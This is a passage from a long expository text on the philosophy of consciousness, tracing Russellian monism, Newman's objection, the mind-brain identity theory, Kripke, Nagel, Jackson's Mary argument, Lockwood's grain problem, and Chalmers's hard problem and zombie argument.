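Philosophers now use the name Russellian monism for the view that whatever fills the roles physics describes also makes up consciousness, wholly or in part. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, show how to reach this view by combining Russell's claim about structure with his claim that we know percepts in another way. They add that the name is not meant to describe Russell's own view.

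Scholars disagree about what Russell thought percepts are like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we know something of their intrinsic character and that this knowledge is qualitative. Landini denies that Russell took any of his events to have a qualitative character. If Landini is right, Russell's events cannot supply feelings to fill the roles that physics describes. But his reading is difficult to reconcile with Russell's remark that we know percepts in a way that is not abstract.

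Russell did not regard any qualities that percepts have as mental in themselves. On his account, a patch of red counts as a sensation only when it has the right causes and effects, including effects on memory. His view is therefore closer to panprotopsychism than to Eddington's mind-stuff. Panprotopsychism holds that the basic properties are not phenomenal but make up phenomenal properties when suitably arranged. Russellian monists also tend to say that the properties that underlie physical structure explain why particles behave as they do, but Russell's account of an electron as a string of events joined by laws does not need this further claim.

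Some of the disagreement is about words. Landini has called Russell both a neutral monist and a physicalist. He counts an event as neutral if it can be part of a mind as well as part of a body, so neutral events could all be physical. Commentators also disagree about whether Russell changed his mind between 1921 and 1927. Hamilton, in *Russell and the Metaphysics of Neutral Monism*, finds that his view developed after 1918 but did not change radically. Russell fairly clearly supplied the premises of the modern view but did not draw all of its usual conclusions.

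### Newman's objection

Newman had helped Russell with two chapters of the book and admired it. But he noticed that, taken literally, the claim that we know only the structure of the unperceived world has almost no content.

If we are told only that some relation puts a teaspoon, a shoe, the Moon and Buckingham Palace in order from first to fourth, we learn only that there are four things. Such a relation must exist, because we can write the four in a list, and the relation "comes earlier in the list" orders them. Any four things can be listed in 24 ways. If we are told instead that their order by weight is teaspoon, shoe, palace, Moon, we learn something about them that might have been false.

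Russell's logic makes the objection hard to avoid because it defines a relation as the set of pairs it holds between. The list above therefore gives a relation consisting of six pairs, and more complicated structures work the same way. If we know only that some relation gives the world a structure W, then, as Newman argued, we know only that the world has enough things in it for W. Everything else physicists have discovered about the world's structure would follow from the number of things in it.

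Newman answered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation. He used an example of four events, which he named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. The relation seems artificial when described that way, but it holds in exactly the same cases as a genuine relation, "their names come from different alphabets". Newman thought that one could find a similar device for any structure.

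A defender of Russell would then have to say that the relation that orders the world is important and the others are trivial. Newman objected that no one could tell which was important, because by hypothesis we know only which things these relations hold between, and they all hold between the same things. So importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which he thought absurd.

Hilary Putnam later used an argument related to Newman's against the idea that even an ideal theory might be false. In 1980 G. H. Merrill replied that only some sets of objects correspond to physical properties and relations. One could give Newman the same reply, but Russell would then need a reason to believe that the structure he had inferred belongs to one of these physical relations. The principle that different effects have different causes does not provide one.

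### Russell's concession and the repair

Russell read the article soon after it appeared and wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, prints the letter with the rest of their exchange. Russell accepted that his statements that we know only structure were "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed and had not really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events lie in one continuous space-time and can overlap there, and that we can perceive the relation of overlapping. He had not worked out how far this assumption would answer Newman's objection, or how much it would weaken the rest of his theory.

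Landini thinks that readers have made too much of this letter. Russell wrote in a parenthesis that it is not quite trivial to say how many things the world contains if, as is likely, the number is finite. Landini suggests that he meant "not finite", because the number of things in an infinite series does not settle what kind of order they have. Russell would then have had an answer ready, since he had assumed infinitely many events. But there is no "not" in the typed letter, which Russell corrected by hand. The sentence also makes sense as typed, since stating exactly how many events the universe contains would be quite informative.

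Landini's other point is stronger. Russell claimed to know that unperceived events cause percepts, so he never relied on structure alone. This ties his description to the world, at least for the causes of percepts. It is less clear that this is enough to describe events that no one perceives even indirectly, or the relations among them. Accepting Landini's point also means accepting Newman's main point, because knowing that one event causes another requires knowing more than structure.

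Newman himself had proposed that Russell repair the claim by saying that we know the structure of unperceived events with respect to a particular relation, "causal proximity", and that we know directly what this relation is. The claim would then no longer be trivial. For example, the claim might be that of four events, the first overlaps the second, the second the third, and the third the fourth, and that no others overlap. Most sets of four events do not fit this description, and listing pairs of events does not change which ones overlap.

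Newman also pointed out difficulties with this repair. People learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, and it is not obvious that the same idea applies inside an atom. In his reply to Russell, he said he could make sense of unperceived things happening one after another but could not apply the notion of spatial separation to them so directly. The repair is particularly awkward for Russell because he had argued at length that relations in physical space need not resemble the ones we perceive, and he now has to exempt at least one relation from that argument.

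Russell seems to have accepted the exemption. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he wrote that a statement about the geometry of space-time has empirical content only if the relation that orders space-time comes from experience. He suggested contiguity, which we know from sight and touch, or compresence, which holds between two simultaneous parts of one experience and, he supposed, also between events that nobody experiences. This gives experience a place in physics that Fechner's law did not, since we would understand the basic relation of physical theory by having experiences whose parts stand in it. But Russell offered no independent check that two events inside a star are related in the same way as a sound and a colour that someone notices together.

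Grattan-Guinness judges that Russell never fully dealt with Newman's objection. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel criticised Russell's account of perception in a 1944 volume, Russell said he was surprised that anyone could question the causal theory. The objection may also apply to other versions of that theory. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends it to every theory on which perceiving an object means being affected by it in the right way.

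The repair answers the charge of triviality, provided that we can understand relations such as compresence and causation apart from the experiences in which we first met them. It also does not undermine the central idea about consciousness, since we could know which events in a brain overlap, and which cause which, without knowing how any of them feels. Alter and Nagasawa likewise hold that the question of what has the structure remains even if physicists take notions such as cause and law as primitive.

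Russell could no longer cleanly separate the structure of things, which we could infer everywhere, from their quality, which we could know only in our percepts. Newman pointed out that once Russell allowed that we know one feature of the unperceived world directly, an idealist could ask why we should not know others. Eddington was already claiming much more in his book of the same year.

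## The identity theory, its critics and the return to Russell, 1956 to 1992

Whereas Russell and Eddington made room for experience by asking what physicists leave out, the philosophers who proposed the mind-brain identity theory in the 1950s thought that a complete account of the brain would already include every sensation. Soames (2015) explains in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity* that they were reacting against phenomenalism, the view that statements about physical objects are really about actual and possible experiences, and behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are really about behaviour.

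For behaviourists, an itch is a temporary tendency to scratch. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted this sort of account for knowing, believing and intending, but thought it failed for pains, sensations and mental images, which seem to be events inside a person. He wanted to show that someone can believe in such inner events without being a dualist.

### Lightning and electric charge

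Place claimed that an ache is a brain process, not that the word "ache" means one. People described their aches long before anyone knew about neurons. He compared his claim with the statement that someone's table is an old packing case. "Table" and "packing case" mean different things, and one has to look to find out whether the statement is true, but there is only one object.

His closest comparison was with lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. People can't see the charges by watching a flash carefully, just as the woman with the bent arm can't notice nerve impulses by attending carefully to her ache. Scientists need special methods to detect the charges and the impulses.

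The two sets of observations must also concern the same event, and a correlation does not establish this. The tides vary with the position of the moon, but the two are not the same thing. Place suggested that we identify two things when the scientific theory of one explains our ordinary observations of the other. Charges moving through the air, for example, produce the light that leads an onlooker to report a flash. To show that the ache is a brain process, physiologists would therefore have to explain the woman's reports of it by what happens in her brain.

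Many people feel that this would explain what she says but leave out the ache itself. Place thought that this feeling often rests on a mistake, which he called the phenomenological fallacy. Someone who has stared at a bright red light may report a green afterimage, although nothing green is in front of them or in their brain. Place held that they are reporting only an experience of the sort people normally have when they look at a green patch of light, so there need be no green thing anywhere. The fallacy is to conclude that the green thing is on a private inner screen. Place's account removes the need for such a screen, but the experience still has a feel, and he did not show that a brain process could have it.

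### Smart's case for strict identity

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) defended Place's theory against a longer list of objections. He used "is" to mean strict identity, as in "7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5." He therefore denied that sensations accompany brain processes, since a thing cannot accompany itself.

Smart's main reason for the identity theory was simplicity. Scientists seemed to be on the way to explaining everything in an organism, except its sensations, in terms of its physical parts. If sensations were something extra, they would need laws of their own to connect them to the physical world. Smart called such things "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from the philosopher Herbert Feigl.

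Smart considered the suggestion that such laws might be new basic laws, as those of electromagnetism once were, a precedent that Chalmers would use in 1995. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but ones that relate simple things such as particles. A basic law linking something simple to an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike any known law. He admitted that this view was largely "a confession of faith". His objection is still a fair one to theories that add experience to physics at the level of whole brains, but it has less force against theories that ascribe experience to the particles themselves.

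Smart credited the objection he found hardest to the philosopher Max Black. Suppose a woman's ache is a brain process. She knows nothing about her brain, so she must pick the process out by some other property, and that property seems to be how it feels. The identity theory would then have replaced a dualism of events with a dualism of properties.

Smart answered that people can report a sensation without mentioning any phenomenal property. When they report a yellowish-orange afterimage, they are saying that something is going on in them like what goes on when they really see an orange in good light. He called such language topic-neutral because it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. In the same way, a person who says that someone is in the room may be speaking of the doctor without knowing it. Smart's answer works only if people can tell that two things are alike without being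 able to say how, and he was not sure that they can.

The British philosopher Michael Lockwood made a simpler objection in *The Grain Problem* (1992). If Smart were right, a person blind from birth could understand reports of afterimages as fully as a sighted person does, which Lockwood considered absurd. Smart's translation does seem to leave out what the sighted person knows.

Place regarded the identity theory as a scientific hypothesis. Smart agreed only in part. He thought experiments could show that sensations depend on the brain rather than the heart, but that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experience and experience causes nothing. He compared epiphenomenalism with the theory of the naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. Both fit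 all possible evidence, and Smart rejected both for leaving too many facts unexplained. *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Smart's paper, credits him with defending a realist and physicalist view of sensations when behaviourism was at its height.

### Feigl's double knowledge

Feigl, who had studied in Vienna with the philosopher Moritz Schlick, reached the identity theory by a different route. His long 1958 essay, which Feigl (1967) reissued with a postscript as *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, drew heavily on Schlick and to a lesser extent on Russell.

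Like Russell, Feigl thought that even a complete physiological description of the woman's brain would leave open what the events in it are like for her. He concluded that the events a physiologist describes are the experiences she has, and that people therefore have two kinds of access to them.

Some people find the identity absurd because a surgeon who opens a skull sees grey tissue and no aches. Feigl thought that they confuse a brain process with the way a brain looks. The grey appearance is an effect of the brain on the surgeon's eyes, and it is evidence of what goes on in the brain as smoke is evidence of fire. Smart and Feigl agreed that an ache is a brain process. Smart tried to describe the ache without mentioning its feel, whereas Feigl took the feel to be what the physiologist's terms refer to.

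Feigl imagined an instrument, the autocerebroscope, that would show people their own nerve activity on a screen. An angry person might see a pattern swell as the anger grew. Feigl thought no more direct evidence for the identity was conceivable. But he granted that the result would fit equally well with parallelism, on which mental and physical events run side by side. He preferred identity for its economy.

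Feigl thought that only small regions of space-time, the brains of living and awake creatures, have an "inner light", whereas Eddington spread mind through nature. Panpsychists argue by analogy with ourselves, but Feigl pointed out that by the same analogy insects, which behave so differently from us, must have very different experiences, which he left to poets to imagine. He also rejected the view that physics gives us only form and experience only content, because much of what we know about our own experiences is also about relations, for instance that orange is more like red than like green.

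Feigl saw a puzzle in his view. A uniform patch of green, as someone sees it, is simple, but the nerve activity involved is very complicated. He suggested that one area of the brain might scan another and register only its gross features, and he left the details to science.

### Kripke: heat and pain

Place and Smart thought that the identity of sensations with brain processes was contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in 1970, that no identity of this kind can be contingent.

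He began with what he called rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation. "The highest mountain on Earth" is not rigid, because another mountain might have been higher. "Everest" is rigid, since a situation in which some other mountain was higher would still be one in which Everest was Everest. In *Naming and Necessity* Kripke then used a short proof, in which □ means "necessarily":

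1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: □(x = x).
2. If x = y, whatever is true of x is true of y.
3. It is true of x that it is necessarily identical with x.
4. So if x = y, then □(x = y).

If two rigid designators name the same thing, it could not have been two things. People may still need evidence to find out that the names refer to the same thing. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus, seen in the evening, and Phosphorus, seen in the morning, are both Venus, but Hesperus and Phosphorus could not have been different planets.

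Let A be a particular pain and B the brain state that an identity theorist says it is. If A is B, then A is necessarily B. Yet it seems that B could have occurred, with every neuron in the same condition, while the person felt nothing. An identity theorist cannot simply admit this possibility, as Smart had done. Smart answered the objection that he could imagine turning to stone and still having pains by saying that he could equally imagine that lightning was not electrical.

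Kripke answered that the two cases differ. Heat is the motion of molecules, and it too seems as if it might have been something else. But when we try to imagine heat without molecular motion, we really imagine something else producing the *feeling* of heat in us. The heat of a fire is distinct from that feeling, since the fire would be hot even if nobody could feel it. This explains why the identity of heat with molecular motion looks contingent although it is necessary.

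The explanation fails for pain, because pain cannot occur without the feeling of pain, nor the feeling without pain. So a person who imagines B without the feeling of pain has imagined B without pain, and if B can occur without pain, pain is not B.

The lightning comparison was therefore less helpful than it seemed. Smart specified that by "lightning" he meant the public flash, not its look to an observer, which he took to be a further brain state. Physicists could identify the flash with an electric discharge because they had set its look aside. An identity theory of sensation cannot do this, because the look or feel is what it has to identify.

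Kripke's argument does not prove that pain is distinct from every brain state, because it relies on the impression that brain state B could occur without pain. An identity theorist may distrust that impression, but must then explain its strength in some other way. Chalmers later applied the same kind of reasoning to a complete physical copy of a person.

### Nagel's bat

In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel assumed that bats have experience. Many bats find their way by emitting high-pitched calls and detecting the echoes, a sense that humans lack. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in the dark, but that is only imagining what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought that even knowing every fact about its nervous system would not tell him.

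Nagel explained the difficulty by comparing experience with lightning. Scientists understand lightning better by relying less on how it looks to humans, and a creature with quite different senses could understand it as well as we do. The same method seems to take us further from understanding experience, because we want to understand how an experience seems to the creature that has it, and the method leaves out that creature's point of view.

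Nagel thought that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. A physicalist can accept much of this and say that a bat's experience is wholly physical, though humans cannot imagine it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* makes the related criticism that the bat example raises distracting questions about the limits of human imagination, on which physicalists need not take a position.

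### Jackson's Mary

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson avoided those questions in 1982 with an example about a human being who has an ordinary human experience. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned from a black-and-white television everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including everything about how people see colours. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument runs as follows:

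1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. She could not have worked this out from what she already knew.
4. If physicalism were true, she could have worked it out.
5. So physicalism is false.

An earlier version of the idea dates from 1925, when the philosopher C. D. Broad described an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who knows the structure of ammonia but cannot predict its smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physicalist could simply say that the archangel would know the smell. A physicalist who says the same of Mary has to explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves the room.

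The fourth step concerns the difference between fixing a fact and allowing someone to deduce it. Physicalists claim that the physical facts fix all the others, but one fact can fix another that nobody can deduce from it. The fact that H₂O covers most of the planet fixes the fact that water does, but no one could deduce the second from the first by reason alone. Jackson replied in 1995 that the deduction fails only because it leaves out another physical fact, that H₂O is the stuff that fills the lakes, looks clear and so on. Once we add that fact, the conclusion follows. Mary already has all the physical facts, so if physicalism is true, she should be able to make the corresponding deduction.

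Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis answered that Mary gains no new information, only the abilities to recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it. Someone who has read everything about bicycles and then learns to ride one likewise gains an ability, not a fact that was missing from the books. However, Mary can reason with what she has learned. She can think that if seeing red is like *this*, it is not like *that*, and an ability cannot be the "if" part of a thought. Others say that Mary becomes acquainted with red, as a traveller who has read about a city becomes acquainted with it by visiting. Critics accept this but doubt that it is all that happens.

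Many physicalists now favour the reply that Mary gains a new concept. She already knew the fact under a neurophysiological description, and now she can also think about it using a concept that people usually acquire by having the experience. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, contrasts this with the older physicalists, who recognised only physical and functional mental concepts and so denied that Mary learns any new truth. The newer reply also suggests an answer to Kripke, which is that pain and B might seem separable because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one thing.

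Chalmers objects that a concept rich enough to explain what Mary learns may itself involve something non-physical. If she thinks of red as *this* quality, one can ask what the quality is. The reply also shows only how the identity could be true although Mary cannot deduce it. To give a reason to believe it, defenders of the identity still need Smart's appeal to simplicity or an argument from causal closure.

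Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she might examine her own brain, find the activity that goes with seeing blue, and spot the trick. We may underestimate what it would mean to know every physical fact. But identifying a colour from a brain scan seems different from knowing beforehand what it is like to see it. Others, notably Daniel Stoljar, suggest that her lectures omitted some of the physical facts.

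Jackson originally combined his argument with epiphenomenalism, which has the odd result that the way red looks to Mary plays no part in causing her to exclaim when she sees the tomato. In the late 1990s he gave up the argument and became a physicalist.

### Maxwell's answer to Kripke

The American philosopher Grover Maxwell, whom Feigl thanked for his help with the postscript, published a different answer to Kripke in 1978. He accepted that if pain is a brain event, it is necessarily one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the assumption that we know from common sense, physics and neurophysiology "what brain events are like". In his view, we learn only the structure of brain events from those sources, and the pain itself may be what has that structure.

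This allows Maxwell's defender to treat pain much as Kripke treated heat. When we seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, we imagine something else that produces the same sensation in us. Similarly, when we seem to imagine the brain event B without pain, we may be imagining a different event with the same structure. We would then be mistaking that event for B because we identify B by the pattern of causes and effects that physiologists record, which another event could have had.

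The answer depends on what physiologists' words refer to. If "firing of C-fibres" names the particular kind of event that has this structure in us, Maxwell can say that it is necessarily painful. If it applies to anything with the right structure, the painless substitute also counts as C-fibres firing, so pain is not identical with C-fibres firing. Maxwell can keep the identity theory on the first reading, but it is not the theory Smart wanted, since it gives pain a nature that no physical theory describes and that we know of only because we feel it.

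Lockwood presented this as the reverse of Smart's theory. Smart held that our reports of experience are topic-neutral and that scientists find out what the reports are about. Russell held that the descriptions in physics are topic-neutral and that experience acquaints us with a little of what they are about. Lockwood thought no approach to the mind-body problem other than Russell's held out "the slightest promise", and he also gave the fullest account of its main difficulty.

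### The grain problem

If the woman's ache is a brain event, and she knows it as it is in itself, it should resemble what physiologists find in her brain, at least in structure. Lockwood credits the objection that it does not, called the grain problem, to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and divides it into three parts.

One difficulty is that experience is smoother than brain activity. A note on a violin can sound perfectly even while billions of neurons are changing their electrical state as charged atoms cross their membranes. Another is that everything in the brain has a place in three-dimensional space, but our experience as a whole seems to have no corresponding layout. A third is that a sound is nothing like a flash, yet neurons that respond to sound are much like neurons that respond to light, and the particles that make them up are more alike still. Lockwood compared getting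 such variety from such similar parts to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint.

Giving each particle a trace of colour does not help. The particles in a brain are broadly interchangeable, so the same ones might later take part in hearing or smelling, and one would then have to explain what had happened to the colour.

On the Russellian view, the smoothness cannot be explained in the way we explain why a newspaper photograph made of black dots looks smooth from a distance. The photograph looks smooth because the eye passes on only some of the information in it, whereas nothing comes between the woman and her ache. Feigl's suggestion that one brain area scans another faces the same problem. The scanning area also consists of neurons, so if the smooth green patch is an event there, its smoothness still needs explaining.

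Others pointed out that brains have large-scale properties, just as water is liquid although no molecule is. Lockwood replied that water is liquid entirely because of what its molecules do. If someone were directly aware of the water, he argued, it would be a mystery why they noticed the liquidity and none of the molecules. He made the same objection to Maxwell, who had hoped to match experience to "middle-sized" structure, between quantum events and everyday objects.

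Maxwell might have meant that new qualities emerge at that level. Lockwood did not object to emergence as such. He thought that unknown laws might produce experience from particles that have only their familiar properties, and he called it a *non sequitur* to conclude that electrons must have a primitive form of consciousness because we are made of them. New qualities might well account for the variety of experience, but they would probably be as uneven as the neurons they came from. A ring of separate electrical centres could produce the experience of an unbroken circle only through a perfectly smooth field, which quantum mechanics does not allow.

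### Lockwood's observables

Lockwood, who had developed his own solution in *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989), questioned the assumption that the finest structure is the only real one. In quantum mechanics an observable is, roughly, a question that a measurement can answer, such as where a particle is or how much energy it has. Physicists can describe one state by means of different observables, and it may look simple in one description and composite in another. The spin of an electron is a small example. If it is certain to point up when physicists measure it along a vertical axis, its state is also an equal combination of left and right along a horizontal axis:

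up = (left + right) / √2

The theory favours neither description, and Lockwood argued that it also favours neither coarse nor fine structure. An observable can give a quantum field's average over a region, but not its value at an exact point. The region can be as small as one likes but cannot shrink to a point. So there is no bottom level at which the world has its true structure.

He proposed that consciousness goes with a subsystem of the brain, not necessarily one an anatomist would recognise, and with a preferred set of observables on it. These observables are the axes of a space in which each point is a possible state of awareness. The colours a person can see occupy one part of this space. When someone sees red, certain observables have certain values, and the red is what it is like for them to have those values. Experiences would then belong to physics, since each would be a set of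 values of physical quantities.

A physiologist who studies the same brain uses different observables. Lockwood compared the two sets of observables to cuts through a block of wood. A cut across the grain shows rings and a cut along it shows nearly parallel lines, but both patterns belong to the same block. In the same way, a smooth green patch and a mass of nerve impulses could be aspects of one state, with no inner picture between the woman and her brain.

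This makes the mismatch in structure less mysterious, though Lockwood offered it only as "a few hints towards a solution". He gave no laws for deriving the difference between a sound and a flash, and he conceded that physical theory gives no reason why the world should contain conscious points of view at all. If quantum mechanics treats all observables alike, it cannot explain why consciousness prefers some of them. Lockwood said this preference exists only from the perspective of consciousness.

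He also could not say which observables they are. He compared our situation with that of the characters in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who learn that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. Our experiences are answers to certain questions about our brains, but we do not know the questions. Until someone identifies the observables, no physicist can calculate their values for a given brain and compare them with what that person feels.

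## Chalmers's naturalistic dualism, 1994 to 2003

David Chalmers argued that physicists' descriptions will leave experience out as long as they cover only how things are related and how those relations change. He therefore doubted that any choice of quantities would be enough to account for experience, including the quantum quantities where Lockwood had looked for it. From 1994 onwards he proposed adding experience to the basic features of the world, and he tried to say what laws would connect it with the others.

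### The hard problem

At ten, Chalmers got glasses for short sight, and the world suddenly looked deeper. In *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, the journalist John Horgan (2023) writes that Chalmers roughly understood how the brain combines information from two eyes and could see how that would help him catch a ball, but not why it should also make the world look so vivid.

Chalmers uses "easy problems" for questions such as how the brain helps someone catch a ball, how people tell one stimulus from another, and how they report on their own states and control what they do. He expects the details to take a century or two, but researchers know what a solution would be like. Each problem concerns a function, and they can explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained the gene, for example, by showing how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information.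 Someone who accepts that explanation and still asks why DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene".

The hard problem is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience. Even if neuroscientists explained how the woman with the bent arm detects the pressure, moves the arm and says that it hurts, it would still make sense to ask why the arm aches.

The phrase "hard problem" caught on after Chalmers used it in a talk in Tucson, Arizona, in 1994. He has never claimed the idea was new. In *On the Problem of Consciousness and the Nature of Philosophy*, an interview with Filosofisk supplement, he described the distinction between the easy and hard problems as five minutes of "saying the obvious" before the real argument.

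In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* he applied it to the leading scientific theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that experience depends on groups of neurons firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second, which might explain how the brain connects an object's colour with its shape. Bernard Baars had suggested that the contents of consciousness are whatever a central "workspace" makes available to many specialised processes. Chalmers thought such theories might well identify the processes that accompany experience, but did not explain why connecting or sharing information should feel like anything. Koch had said much the same in 1992, when he proposed to leave subjective feelings aside because the problem they pose might not have a scientific solution.

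### Structure and dynamics

Perhaps the gap will close as science advances. Chalmers calls people who expect this type-C materialists. Nagel, for example, had suggested that we may be like early Greek philosophers hearing that matter is energy, who would have lacked the concepts to understand how that could be true. In 2002 Chalmers answered with an argument in three steps:

1. Physical descriptions are descriptions of structure and dynamics.
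2. Whatever one can deduce from such descriptions is itself a matter of structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody can deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

To support the first step, Chalmers points out that physicists place particles and fields in space and time and give them properties such as mass, charge and a quantum state. They define each property by a mathematical space of possible values and by the effects that states with those values have on other states. Relativity and quantum mechanics added new structures and dynamics, but nothing of a different kind. Physicists introduce new properties to explain how things move and interact, so he expects future theories to be similar. He allows that physicists might instead one day include experience itself in a theory, or describe whatever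 fills the roles of mass and charge. Either would go beyond what we now call physics in the way he thinks is necessary.

The second step allows for surprising results. The laws governing water molecules imply that ice floats, which is not obvious from the laws, but floating is still a matter of where things are and how they move. Representation is a possible counterexample. One might argue that the physical facts imply that a brain state represents damage to the arm, and that representing damage in the right way is what it is to feel an ache. Chalmers replies that "represents" changes its meaning between the two claims. If it means that the state responds to damage and leads to suitable behaviour, this follows from the physical facts but does not imply an ache. If it means that the woman has an experience as if of damage, it does imply an experience, but it no longer follows from the physical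 facts.

The third step is the most contentious, because experiences have a structure too. As Feigl had pointed out, some colours look more alike than others, and one ache can be stronger than another. Chalmers says that these are relations between particular feelings, and that someone could know the abstract pattern without knowing the feelings, as Mary could in her black-and-white room. Anyone who thinks that Mary would already know what red looks like will not accept this. The argument therefore depends on much the same intuition as Jackson's, but it adds a reason to think that future discoveries about the brain won't make a difference, since they will also be about structure and dynamics.

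The philosopher Colin McGinn suggested that consciousness has an explanation but that human minds cannot form the concept it requires. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a 1997 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, asked what sort of concept this could be. If it concerned only structure and function, it would leave the same gap, and if it concerned something else, physical descriptions as we know them would not imply that it applied to anything.

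### Zombies, water and XYZ

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. The woman's zombie twin would have every particle in the same place, and would pull her arm free and complain that it hurt. Chalmers does not think zombies exist, and he thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. He asks whether there could have been a world physically identical to ours but without experience, because physicalism is false if there could.

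The usual objection is that we can conceive of impossible things. Before chemists analysed water, people could coherently suppose that it was not H₂O. But if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. So perhaps zombies are also conceivable but impossible. Chalmers answers by distinguishing two ways a possible world can make a statement true.

We might imagine a world whose lakes and rivers contain a clear, drinkable liquid that looks like water but is another compound, XYZ. We can think of this world in two ways. First, we can treat it as our own world. If we discovered that we had been drinking XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is not H₂O. In Chalmers's terms, the world *verifies* the statement "water is not H₂O". Second, we can take it as settled that our water is H₂O and treat the XYZ world as a way things might have gone. It then contains no water, only something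 that resembles it, so it does not *satisfy* the statement.

On this account, people who thought that water might not be H₂O had in mind a genuinely possible world that verifies what they thought. Chalmers suggests that, in general, if reasoning alone cannot rule a statement out, some possible world verifies it.

Now let P be all the truths of microphysics and let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that the woman's arm aches. The argument runs:

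1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, some world verifies it.
3. If some world verifies it, then either some world satisfies it, or experience depends on what fills the roles that physicists describe.
4. If some world satisfies it, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false, or experience depends on what fills those roles.

The argument needs its third step because the XYZ world verifies a statement without satisfying it. Chalmers argues that this cannot happen with Q, because whatever feels like an ache is an ache, whereas a liquid can seem to be water without being water. So a world that verifies "there is no ache" also satisfies it.

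That leaves P. The word "charge" may work like the word "water" and refer to whatever fills the role of charge in our world. If so, a world where something else filled that role would verify P, since it would have all the structure that physicists describe, but it would not satisfy P, since it would not contain what we call charge. If this difference explains why nothing aches there, then aches in our world depend on what fills the physical roles. Maxwell had relied on this possibility in his answer to Kripke, and Chalmers includes it in his conclusion.

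### The physicalist replies

Chalmers sorts the main positions on consciousness into six types. Holders of the first three are materialists, his word for physicalists.

| Type | What its holders claim | What they conclude about zombies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Once we explain what the brain does, nothing remains to explain | Not really conceivable |
| B | Experience is physical, but we cannot deduce this from physics | Conceivable but impossible |
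| C | We could in principle deduce experience from physics, but not yet | Conceivable only for now |
| D | Experience is not physical and affects matter | Possible |
| E | Experience is not physical and has no effect on matter | Possible |
| F | Experience is, or consists of, what fills the physical roles | Depends on whether "physical" covers what fills the roles |

Type-A materialists often compare the hard problem to earlier problems that turned out not to need a special explanation. Dennett imagined a vitalist, who believes living things need a special force, insisting that biologists have explained growth and reproduction but not life. Chalmers replied that real vitalists doubted that mere matter could grow and reproduce, and that their doubts went away once biologists found the mechanisms. By contrast, someone who worries about the hard problem can grant that neurons perform all the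 functions and still have the same worry.

Paul Churchland imagined someone with a similar worry about light, that physicists explain electromagnetic waves but not luminosity. Chalmers argued that the only thing this person could reasonably think was missing is what it is like to see light, which is the original problem again.

Dennett also reported that when he examined his own mind, he found only reactions and abilities to explain. Chalmers thought this left out the most obvious items, such as the feel of an emotion and the visual field itself. He cited informal surveys in which most people, even at Dennett's university, thought something more needed explaining. These results make Dennett's view surprising, but they cannot show that it is wrong. Chalmers accepts that the dispute ultimately depends on whether one thinks there is anything further to explain.

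Type-B materialists agree that there is something further to explain but say that it is identical to a physical state, just as water is identical to H₂O. Chalmers objects that a complete physical description of the world would let us work out that H₂O fills the lakes and falls as rain, and therefore that it is water, but would not let us work out which brain state is an ache. The identity would have to be a basic principle that nothing else explains, and elsewhere in science the only principles of that kind are fundamental laws. Chalmers therefore thinks that calling it an identity is unjustified.

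Type-B materialists have to reject the second premise of the argument above and say that no possible world verifies "P and not Q", even though reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks the premise holds for water, heat and Kripke's other examples, so he sees their rejection of it as a special exception for consciousness, made to save physicalism.

Some philosophers have tried to justify the exception. Christopher Hill gave a psychological explanation of why we seem able to conceive of zombies. Chalmers replied that our belief that there might be red squares could also be given a psychological explanation, and that this would not make the belief false. Hill needs a reason why our judgements about zombies are less reliable than others.

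Brian Loar appealed to the kind of concept we use when we recognise something as "that sort of thing again". A gardener may recognise a plant without knowing its scientific name, and so think about the same species as a botanist without realising it. Loar thought we likewise recognise our own brain states when we feel them. But the gardener can miss the connection because a plant's appearance is distinct from its species, whereas Loar denied that we recognise pain by anything separate from the pain. In Chalmers's view, this difference removes the reason for thinking that the recognitional concept and the scientific one could refer to the same thing.

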